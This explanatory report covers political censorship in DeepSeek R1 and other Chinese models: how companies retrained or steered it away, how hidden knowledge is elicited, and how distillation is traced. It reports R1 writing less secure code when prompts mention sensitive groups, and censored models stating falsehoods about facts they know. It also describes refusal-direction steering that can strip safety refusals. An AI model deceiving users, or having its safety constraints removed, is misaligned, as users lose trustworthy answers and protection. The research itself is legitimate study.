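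In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with sign-up and administration pages but no working login checks, so anyone could open the page that managed users' accounts. Its repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its reasoning trace often contained a full plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without a filter, so R1's training must have produced these refusals.

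CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and this association may have affected its code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

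The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions, about six would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. Stronger evidence is that several of the descriptions with significant effects involved subjects sensitive in China. The grader was also imperfect, agreeing with a human expert on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers. The Tibet prompt differed from the baseline in two ways, because it added both Tibet and an industrial control system.

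CrowdStrike's explanation is harder to accept because, in its own tests, the largest Llama model distilled from R1 showed much the same security problem, often in a more extreme form, even though it has almost none of R1's censorship. The distilled model may have learned the negative associations without the censorship, or the insecure code may have another cause, such as the way ordinary web text describes these groups. CrowdStrike does not report how much the same words changed the code of the Western models it tested, which would help show whether the problem is specific to R1's political training.

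## How Chinese political constraints are removed from open-weight models

Because R1 is open-weight, other companies have been able to change its politics. In February 2025, about a month after R1 came out, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Microsoft followed in April and the Spanish company Multiverse Computing in November. All three companies report that their versions almost never refuse such questions. It is harder to tell whether the answers are accurate and balanced, and the companies' tests mostly did not measure this.

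### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity's experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. The company then built a multilingual classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and used it to find users' questions about these topics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that Perplexity kept only questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and whose users had given explicit permission. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the search produced 40,000 prompts, and the company discarded any that contained personal information.

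Users' questions often touch on politics only indirectly. In an example from eWeek, someone asks how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no forecast. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity paired each prompt with a factual answer and a reasoning trace in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. R1 skips its reasoning when it censors, so it needed the traces to learn to reason about censored subjects as well as answer questions about them.

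Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 multilingual examples. According to the model's download page, *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or "overly sanitized" answers. They found none from R1 1776, while the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions and DeepSeek-V3 about 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored around 5%, which suggests that the judges counted some ordinary caution as censorship. On four standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, R1 1776 scored within about a point of the original R1.

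### Where the replacement answers came from

Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company did not disclose where it got them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it used distillation. If people wrote the answers, Perplexity only trained R1 further. If GPT-4o or Claude wrote them, R1 1776 was distilled from an American model and may have picked up that model's slant. R1 could also have written them itself under different instructions. A model probably wrote most of them, because writing tens of thousands of answers and reasoning traces by hand in about a month would have been very difficult.

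Microsoft has disclosed more about MAI-DS-R1, its version of R1. It trained the model on 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, so it was both teacher and student in this distillation, and no American model needed to supply the replacement answers.

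Microsoft does not explain how it got usable answers from R1, which censors these subjects. It may have given R1 factual articles to work from, since R1 summarises and translates banned texts without censoring them. It could also have generated many answers and kept the good ones.

### Results for R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft tested both retrained models against the original R1. Its political test had 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 censors, and its safety test had 320 harmful requests.

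| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers addressed the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Mathematics problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

R1 1776 lost more than eight points on mathematics in Chinese, but its scores in English hardly changed. Perplexity's four published benchmarks are in English, so they could not have shown this loss.

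The safety results suggest that a developer can remove political constraints and strengthen safety constraints in the same round of training. MAI-DS-R1 complied with fewer than half as many harmful requests as R1, presumably because of the Tulu examples. R1 1776 complied with slightly more of them than R1 did, but the four-point difference on 320 requests could be due to chance.

Microsoft designed the political test and the measure of how well answers addressed the question, so it may have unintentionally favoured its own model. The measure also does not check facts, so a fluent, relevant but false answer could score 4.

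### Removing constraints from inside the model

Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes R1 Slim, a compressed version of R1 from which the company says it removed the weights that stored political restrictions. R1 Slim has at least 300 billion fewer weights than the original's 671 billion. The company compressed the model using tensor networks, a mathematical method from quantum physics for approximating large tables of numbers with smaller ones, and says the method also let it locate the weights behind the restrictions. It then retrained the model to restore accuracy, a process it calls "healing".

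Multiverse reports minimal performance loss on six standard tests. For censorship, it gives sample answers and says that extensive tests found no remaining effect, but it does not publish a censorship rate. It also does not separate the effect of deleting weights from the effect of retraining, which could have weakened the censorship on its own.

Academic researchers have shown that at least some of the censorship corresponds to a direction in a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can find this direction by taking the average difference between states that lead to a refusal and states that lead to an answer. Pushing the state along this direction makes refusals more or less likely, depending on which way it is pushed.

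*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) applied this idea to one of R1's Qwen students. The paper found a direction linked to "thought suppression", in which the model skips its reasoning, often before giving a censored answer. After the researchers adjusted this direction, the student explained why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject and mentioned political suppression and government censorship.

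Such methods can weaken the safety constraints too, because developers often derive the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Multiverse says its method leaves the safety constraints intact. Removing refusals also does not correct false or slanted answers, and most of R1's censored replies are stock answers rather than refusals.

### Independent tests of R1 1776

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to ask R1 1776 their 10,030 questions that R1 censors. R1 1776 censored none of them, but its answers were not always better. For 600 of the questions, the researchers induced the original R1 to answer properly and asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time.

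These percentages compare the two models and do not measure how often either was wrong. R1 1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was not a student leader then, and he signed the charter but did not write it. Perplexity's training had apparently taught the model to give full answers about dissidents even when it lacked the facts.

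The censorship also returned in some copies. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied a smaller version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from the largest Llama model distilled from R1. Its automated search asks a model for sensitive topics, checks which ones the model refuses to discuss, and uses those to find more. In a compressed copy that stored each weight in 8 bits, the search found ten groups of refused topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system. The full version, with 16 bits per weight, refused none of the ten.

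Rounding may explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, a weight was 0.500 in the censored model and Perplexity's training moved it to 0.503. If the compressed format can store only steps of 0.01, the weight rounds back to 0.50. Compression therefore erases only the small changes, and fine-tuning usually makes many of them.

Perplexity had tested the full version but had been running the compressed one in its own commercial service. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues may have run their test after the fix, which would explain why they saw no censorship.

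The evidence about languages is also harder to interpret because China Media Project (2025) tested Perplexity's free service in March 2025, before the fix. It found more nuanced answers in English but largely unchanged ones in Chinese. The Chinese answers described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". When asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the model produced praise for the Chinese government and accusations that foreign critics had political motives. Incomplete training, compression, or both might explain these answers. Microsoft's later result of 99.1% across 11 languages suggests that the full version censors little in any of them, but its answers could still be slanted.

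Rager and colleagues also found that the Llama student refused many politically sensitive topics before Perplexity retrained it. This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the same student censored almost none of its answers to their questions. The difference may come from the methods, since a search for refusals will find some that a fixed list of questions misses. Such a search does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter refusals.

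### Facts that a model knows but denies

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that censored Chinese models have often learned the facts they leave out or misstate, which makes retraining easier. They were looking for ways to make models honest, and Chinese models gave them false answers that had arisen in commercial development. Earlier studies had used models that researchers trained to lie.

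The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects. They kept 100 of those that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the main test. They collected more than 1,500 facts for these 90 questions from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and had a Google model check them. They asked the Qwen3 model and a smaller one each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

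The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as the uncensored OpenAI model did. Qiu and colleagues found related evidence in R1, whose reasoning contained many more of the relevant keywords than its final answer on nearly all of the 99 most heavily censored topics.

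Casademunt and colleagues found that even training on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, made the Qwen models more truthful about censored subjects. The healing stage in Multiverse's method could therefore have removed some censorship by itself. When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, the training made the model less honest. Using a Chinese model to write the replacement answers may therefore be risky, though the comparison used only ten test questions. The researchers' honesty training, by contrast, generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves.

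Two of their methods that need no retraining also made R1-0528, MiniMax M2.5 and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5 considerably more truthful. None of their methods eliminated false answers.

### Slant that remains in the answers

A model can pick up a political slant from the text it learns from, as well as from training to refuse questions or give approved answers. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an American model that had seen little or no Chinese state media. Researchers trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, without teaching it to refuse anything. The new model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. If the training had had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%.

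Removing R1's refusals would leave a slant of this kind in place. In June 2025 China Media Project (2025) examined supposedly uncensored copies of R1 that developers had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that the copies still repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Perplexity's training went further because it supplied new answers, but it used 40,000 prompts on 300 topics, an average of only about 130 per topic. A slant on other topics might survive.

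American models also show some of this influence. The same researchers found that several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A developer who uses one of these models to write replacement answers could pass on some of the slant the training was meant to remove.

### Whether removal adds a new slant

Critics of R1 1776 object that Perplexity replaced one government's politics with another's. The essay *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) argues that the company "merely rebranded" the bias, and points to the model's name, which refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In *Report*, a complaint on Hugging Face, c0rnP1ex called the model an "anti-China propaganda framework".

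Perplexity describes the new answers as unbiased, accurate and factual, and says its tests covered a wide range of sensitive subjects. Multiverse describes its work as technically neutral and has set up an ethics committee with outside advisers to review it.

The critics are right that someone had to choose the topics and the answers. Perplexity's list contains only subjects that the Chinese government censors, so almost every correction moves the model away from Beijing's position. The model might learn to treat criticism of China as correct even when it is false. Perplexity's published tests would not detect this, because they measured evasion and censorship.

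Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and an answer that includes this fact is more accurate than one that omits it, so the objection goes too far if it implies that the old and new answers are equally biased. Fact-checking can settle questions like that one, but not whether Taiwan should be independent or how much weight an answer should give to each side's case. On such questions, the people who write the training answers have to make a political choice, even if they describe both positions.

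There is little direct evidence of a new slant. Naseh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether the original R1 or R1 1776 gave answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. It chose the original R1 about 70% of the time. This shows that R1 1776 was further from one American model, but not in which direction, and factual errors could explain some of the difference. The false claims about the dissident Qin Yongmin exaggerated his prominence, as an anti-Beijing slant would, but they are a single example. A better test would include both true and false accusations against China and check whether the model rejects the false ones.

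### Versions of newer Chinese models

Multiverse Computing has since released a version of a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, without its political refusals, and in July 2026 it did the same for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports that the modified GLM stays within one to three points of the original on most tests. It lost four points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and gained more than four on a programming test. The modified Qwen lost about three and a half points on a test of following instructions.

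The company also says that, on its internal benchmark, both models now respond to sensitive prompts about as often as Llama 3.3 and a Mistral model do. The response rate does not show whether the answers still favour Beijing.

Some companies offer Chinese models without retraining them. When China Media Project tried the version of R1 that Nvidia was selling to businesses in early 2025, it found no sign of retraining, and the model's output included the claim that Taiwan's "reunification" with China was unstoppable. Nvidia's policy makes the developers who use its services partly responsible for adapting models.

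Microsoft appears to have moved on from retraining R1. Microsoft (2025) stated in December that it was no longer collecting data to update MAI-DS-R1, and OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no provider on that marketplace has offered the model since that month. In June 2026 the company released its own reasoning model, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that it does not distil from other laboratories.

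## How a model's origin can be traced

Outsiders cannot easily check Microsoft's statement that its reasoning model was not distilled from other laboratories' models. They can more easily find out whether a developer started from another model's weights, because fine-tuning leaves those weights almost unchanged. A model trained only on another model's answers has its own weights, so the evidence has to come from small patterns in its text.

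### Comparing weights and tokenizers

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls a model "derived" if its developer made it by further training or compressing another model's weights. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies derived models, so it must survive those changes and be absent from unrelated models.

If both models are open-weight, an investigator can compare the numbers directly. Take the same table of weights from each model, write the tables out as two long lists, *a* and *b*, and compute

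$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For tables of a million numbers from two separately trained models, it would usually be within about 0.002 of zero. If fine-tuning shifts each weight by a random 1% of its typical size, the result is still 0.99995. A developer who wants to hide the origin can reorder the neurons, which scrambles the lists without affecting the model's answers, so the investigator may have to match up the neurons before comparing the lists.

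The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a quicker clue. Qwen2.5's has about 152,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, so the two often split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens. Companies that charge by the token reveal this number even when they keep the weights secret. But anyone can copy a public tokenizer without copying the model, so a match is only weak evidence that one model came from the other.

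In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compare models of different sizes and designs. They give each model 250 factual prompts, list the words its last stages of processing favour, and measure how much two models' lists overlap. The average overlap was 0.22 for models with no known relationship and 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. It was highest, at 0.48, for models trained separately on identical data, so a high score does not prove shared weights. For five of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, the method ranked the true base model first for one and second for the other four.

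Other methods need only a model's answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word replies to requests such as "Name a fruit", because a model that gives an unusual reply tends to repeat it. Of 96 online services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. Of the other four, one was running a different model, one could have differed because of a reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. *Stemma* (2026) sorts a model's answers into a fixed set of choices and looks at which prompts lead to which choice. Models derived from the same source often share these patterns, even when their wording differs.

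### How developers identified Composer 2's base

A label left in the API responses of Cursor's Composer 2 showed that the model is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so none of these methods was needed. When Cursor launched the model on 19 March 2026, its published account of the training did not mention Kimi. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives the end of the full label as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", in which "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning and "0317" for 17 March.

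Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That figure does not measure how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi, because further training on code can use a lot of computing and still leave a model's political answers mostly unchanged.

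Cursor had permission to use the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from Moonshot that congratulated Cursor and described an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI. The complaint was about disclosure, and Cursor's co-founder agreed that the company should have named Kimi from the start. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, has the same base. If Cursor had renamed the earlier model's file before launch, outsiders would have had to rely on tests of the model's answers, and the heavy further training would probably have made those tests less reliable.

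### Names and writing style

When a Chinese model introduces itself as Claude, this is weak evidence of distillation, although people often take it as proof. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some models naming more than one. The 11 included models from Ai2 in the United States and Mistral in France. A model can learn to misidentify itself from chatbot conversations that people have posted on the web.

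Developers can also train a model to make fewer mistakes about its identity. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction training greatly reduced these mistakes. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained heavily on GPT's output, did not have the highest rate of them, probably because its developers had cleaned the data about its identity.

Writing style is harder to remove. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) found that shared word sequences were an unreliable guide to a student model's teacher, but that students copied their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns. Newer models can recognise style without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether leading models could tell which laboratory a text came from, using short stories, news articles and opinion pieces written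 by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but accuracy for the other eight laboratories was 35% at most. The judges usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that the judges have seen far more text by Claude and GPT than by Kimi, and so choose a familiar name. The results only partly fit the accusations. Anthropic says Alibaba trained three generations of Qwen on Claude's reasoning, but Qwen's prose looks like GPT's. Both could be true, because training on Claude's solutions to programming problems doesn't necessarily affect how a model writes a story.

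When a student model writes code, its sequence of actions may reveal more about its teacher than its prose does. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on Claude's recorded work. The student used every type of action that its teacher did. But other coding agents also open, search and edit files, so this resemblance alone would not identify an unknown teacher.

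### Statistical traces of the teacher

The strongest published test that needs no watermark comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. It requires an earlier version of the suspect model and a list of possible teachers. Each teacher answers the same questions, and the investigator measures how well both versions of the suspect predict the answers. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, the score is

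$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss per token and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. A higher score means that the suspect has become better at predicting that teacher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier version had a loss of 1.20 on R1's answers and 0.70 on Llama's, while the suspect model has losses of 0.80 and 0.60. The suspect still predicts Llama's answers better, perhaps because Llama writes simpler text. But it improved by 0.40 on R1's answers and by only 0.10 on Llama's, which suggests that R1 was the teacher.

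Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 1,000 answers each from one of three teachers. The test identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students that had improved through training. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The test also correctly identified R1 out of ten candidates for the six R1 students and a seventh model trained on R1's answers.

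Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder, because the true teacher may not be on the list. The researchers so required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two groups of questions. With the margin set using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and never identified the wrong teacher. When the teacher was new to the test and the researchers removed it from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Most of the missed students had learned from Llama, which does not write out long reasoning.

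The test has a more serious weakness in disputes between American and Chinese companies. It failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning from outsiders, though they could run the test themselves with the full text. The test also requires the suspected model's probabilities, which limits it mainly to open-weight models.

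When applied to models of unknown origin, the test ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The dates fit, since R1 came out between the preview of QwQ and the final version. For R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top as possible teachers. R1 also used certain special characters unusually often, as o1 did. But the test compared R1 with a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, so the score reflects everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including newer web text. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation and helped fund the research. The researchers call these results preliminary.

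The same test pointed to R1 and the QwQ preview as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI had published no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead, and they place little trust in the result. Another explanation is that GPT-OSS and R1 both resemble o1, whose reasoning the researchers could not include in the test. A resemblance between two models does not show which one learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third.

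Other recent tests differ in what the investigator needs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether the teacher gives a higher probability to the suspect's text than to text from independent models. This would suit a provider like Anthropic, which has Claude's probabilities but only a rival's text. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train small models with and without a teacher's reasoning to learn what each case looks like. Their test identified every distilled model with the false-alarm rate set at 2%, but they tried only one pair of teacher and student models. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the questions a distiller used by checking how often the student model gives its chosen words a probability near 1, which happens more on questions from its training. A provider could compare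 those questions with its records of suspicious accounts.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well. Normally the choice between them depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a long text follows it.

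A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a slight preference for the same word choices. Tom Sander and colleagues showed this for language models in 2024 and called such watermarks "radioactive". *TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks, including SynthID, the Google method that Claude's watermark is based on. All three left a very clear signal in a small Qwen model. But the test required the student's weights and the exact answers it had trained on, and an outside investigator rarely has both.

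Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that needs only the suspect's text:

1. The provider has its model answer a set of questions many times, once under the real key and once under each of 999 decoy keys.
2. For each set of answers, it calculates how training on them would change the weights of a small, unrelated model.
3. It does the same for answers from the suspect, and removes the changes that text from ordinary models would also cause.
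4. It ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. An innocent model would put the real key first only one time in 1,000.

The researchers distilled 1,200 student models of 24 types from one teacher, using mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier test detected 29% and 1%, respectively.

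The table shows how these results change when a developer alters the data or the student. All rows use a small Qwen student, a watermark that depends on three preceding tokens, and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Change to the data or the student | Students detected |
|---|---|
| None | 95–100% |
| Compression of the weights to 8 bits | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 93% |
| Light paraphrasing of the teacher's answers | 70% |
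| Moderate or heavy paraphrasing | 0% |
| Fine-tuning afterwards on multilingual mathematics | 4% |
| Fine-tuning afterwards on code and science | 1% |
| Answers without a watermark make up 90% of the data | About 1% |

Models not distilled from the teacher would have a rate of 1%. In this experiment, students trained on paraphrased answers did better at school mathematics than the others, so paraphrasing had no drawback for the distiller. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher showed almost no sign of the watermark in ordinary conversation, so an investigator has to test a model on the subject it learned from the teacher.

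Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its published counts of exchanges by Chinese laboratories end in July, so Claude's answers in those exchanges presumably carry no watermark. Code, one of the laboratories' main targets, also has a weaker watermark than prose because a program allows less choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that unusual sampling settings can make the watermark unreliable for six older models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI focuses on marking images and audio.

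Developers can also plant a fingerprint in a model's weights, for example by training it to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this requires costly retraining and can make the model worse. A fingerprint helps identify copies of the weights, but if a distiller never sends the secret prompt, the student model will not learn the reply.

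### How much a positive result proves

Imagine a test that catches 95% of distilled models and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If one model in ten is distilled, then 100 of every 1,000 models are, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 18 of the other 900. The probability that a flagged model is really distilled is

$$\frac{95}{95+18} \approx 84\%$$

If only one model in 100 were distilled, the same test would flag about 10 distilled models and 20 others, and the probability that a flagged model was distilled would fall to 32%.

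Public web text can cause more false alarms. People have posted chatbot answers online since late 2022, and developers who never sent a request to the teacher collect these answers with other web text. Suppose that 300 of the 900 other models have absorbed enough of the teacher's answers that the test flags 40% of those models. That adds 120 false alarms to the 12 from the remaining 600, and the probability that a flagged model was distilled from the teacher falls to 95 out of 227, or 42%. A second test would not help much, because the same web pages could cause false alarms in both.

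Real tests can be less accurate than this invented one. With teachers it had not seen before, Rawat and colleagues' method detected 68% of students and produced a false accusation in 26% of cases. If those rates held for models in general and one in ten was distilled, only about 22% of the accusations would be right. The rates come from just 19 students, so the true figure could be quite different.

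A watermark has the same problem with web text. It can show that a model learned from Claude's words, but those words could have come from a public dataset. Anthropic would still need its account records to show that a particular company collected them from Claude.

### A chain of several models

Many models learn from others indirectly. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to read the papers, code and data descriptions behind four well-documented releases. The paper confirmed 1,060 links to other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The models' own developers did not know about some of these links.

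One chain leads from Claude to DR Tulu, a research model from Ai2. According to the main text of DR Tulu's paper, its training data came from OpenAI models, but an appendix adds data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In another chain, Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value, and Hugging Face trained a small classifier on the ratings. The classifier selected pages for a mathematics dataset that was used to train the model SmolLM3. Llama influenced SmolLM3's training data without generating any of it, so a search for Llama's style would find nothing.

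Chinese models have influenced American ones in a similar way. Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to judge some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning when there was no checkable right answer. Nvidia built a grader from a larger Qwen3 model to train one of its Nemotron models. In both cases the Chinese model's preferences could affect the American one, but the published evidence does not show whether it passed on any political preferences.

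To see what evidence of a model's origin survives a chain of distillation, suppose someone posts 100,000 of Claude's answers as a public dataset. A developer fine-tunes Qwen on them and releases the weights. A second developer then trains Llama on the fine-tuned Qwen's answers.

| Step | Evidence if nobody alters the text | Evidence after paraphrase, translation or mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude to dataset | Account records, watermark, dataset description | Account records and description; the watermark may be gone |
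| Dataset to Qwen student | Qwen's weights, watermark signal, better prediction of Claude's answers | Qwen's weights; weak or no watermark signal |
| Qwen student to Llama student | Llama's weights, better prediction of the Qwen student's answers | Llama's weights; perhaps some similarity to the Qwen student |

The base model is the easiest thing to identify at every step, but in the last step the base is Llama, not Claude or Qwen. Any remaining trace of a teacher would probably lead to the Qwen student, because the text came from it. Chang and colleagues followed watermarks through one generation of students, and a second generation would learn from text in which the watermark is already faint.

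When another model translates Claude's text, it replaces all of Claude's words and so removes the watermark. A model that paraphrases the text also leaves its own patterns in it, and Rawat and colleagues do not know whether their test would then identify the original teacher, the paraphrasing model or neither.

A public dataset helps investigators because they can read it. In the experiments with longer watermark patterns, a test that used the student's weights and the rewritten answers still caught 95% of students after moderate paraphrasing. That test would have been impossible if the distiller had kept the rewritten answers private.

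A student model can retain its teacher's values after this evidence is gone. A paraphrase of Claude's answer about Taiwan can express the same opinion in different words, and in Tang and Yen's experiment, some of a teacher's attitude to harm survived the paraphrasing of science answers. The Llama student could therefore end up with some of Claude's opinions even when no available test would link the two models.

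### Disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template for this summary, providers list large public datasets and, in a section on synthetic data, any models on the market that generated data for them.

In the example, the second developer would have to name the Qwen student. The first developer did not generate the data, so its summary could list the public dataset without mentioning Claude. To trace the second model to Claude, a reader would have to look up both summaries and then find a description of the dataset's origin, which whoever posted it may not have provided. Tracing also fails if either developer does not offer its model in the EU or does not know where its data came from.

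Licences cover other parts of the chain. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model, so smaller products can leave Kimi's name out. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's "output or results" to improve other large language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether this covers the ratings that helped to select SmolLM3's data.

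Such terms can also change which teacher a developer chooses. For three of Olmo 3's datasets, Ai2 recreated existing methods using Qwen models as teachers because their terms were more permissive, and in two cases it said explicitly that they replaced Llama. Restrictions on using an American model's outputs thus gave an American laboratory a reason to train on a Chinese model's outputs, which Ai2 disclosed.

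## How providers enforce their terms against distillers

Customers must accept the provider's terms of service before using Claude, GPT or Gemini. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API contain a similar ban. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to develop competing models, and its *Preserved thinking* says the company's terms prohibit "industrial-scale illicit distillation". These bans apply to every subject, so a laboratory that trains a competing model on Claude's answers about algebra breaks Anthropic's terms just as much as one that uses its opinions about Taiwan.

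Chinese laboratories also break a rule about who may be a customer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't comply by promising not to train on Claude's answers, because it isn't allowed to have an account.

### Why lawsuits offer little

A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms and, in principle, sue for damages. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation.

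A provider can enforce its terms only against parties who agreed to them. Suppose a proxy service opens accounts under false names, resells the access and keeps copies of its customers' conversations. A laboratory then buys the copies, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The proxy service broke the terms, but the laboratory may never have accepted them. The provider could argue that the laboratory induced the breach, but would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the terms and encouraged the proxy service to break them. A developer who later finds the same conversations in a public dataset is even further removed from the breach.

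Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a provider's terms, but American law protects only works with a human author, and a model's answer may not have one. Providers' terms also usually give customers any rights in the output, so the provider might not own the copyright even if a court recognised one.

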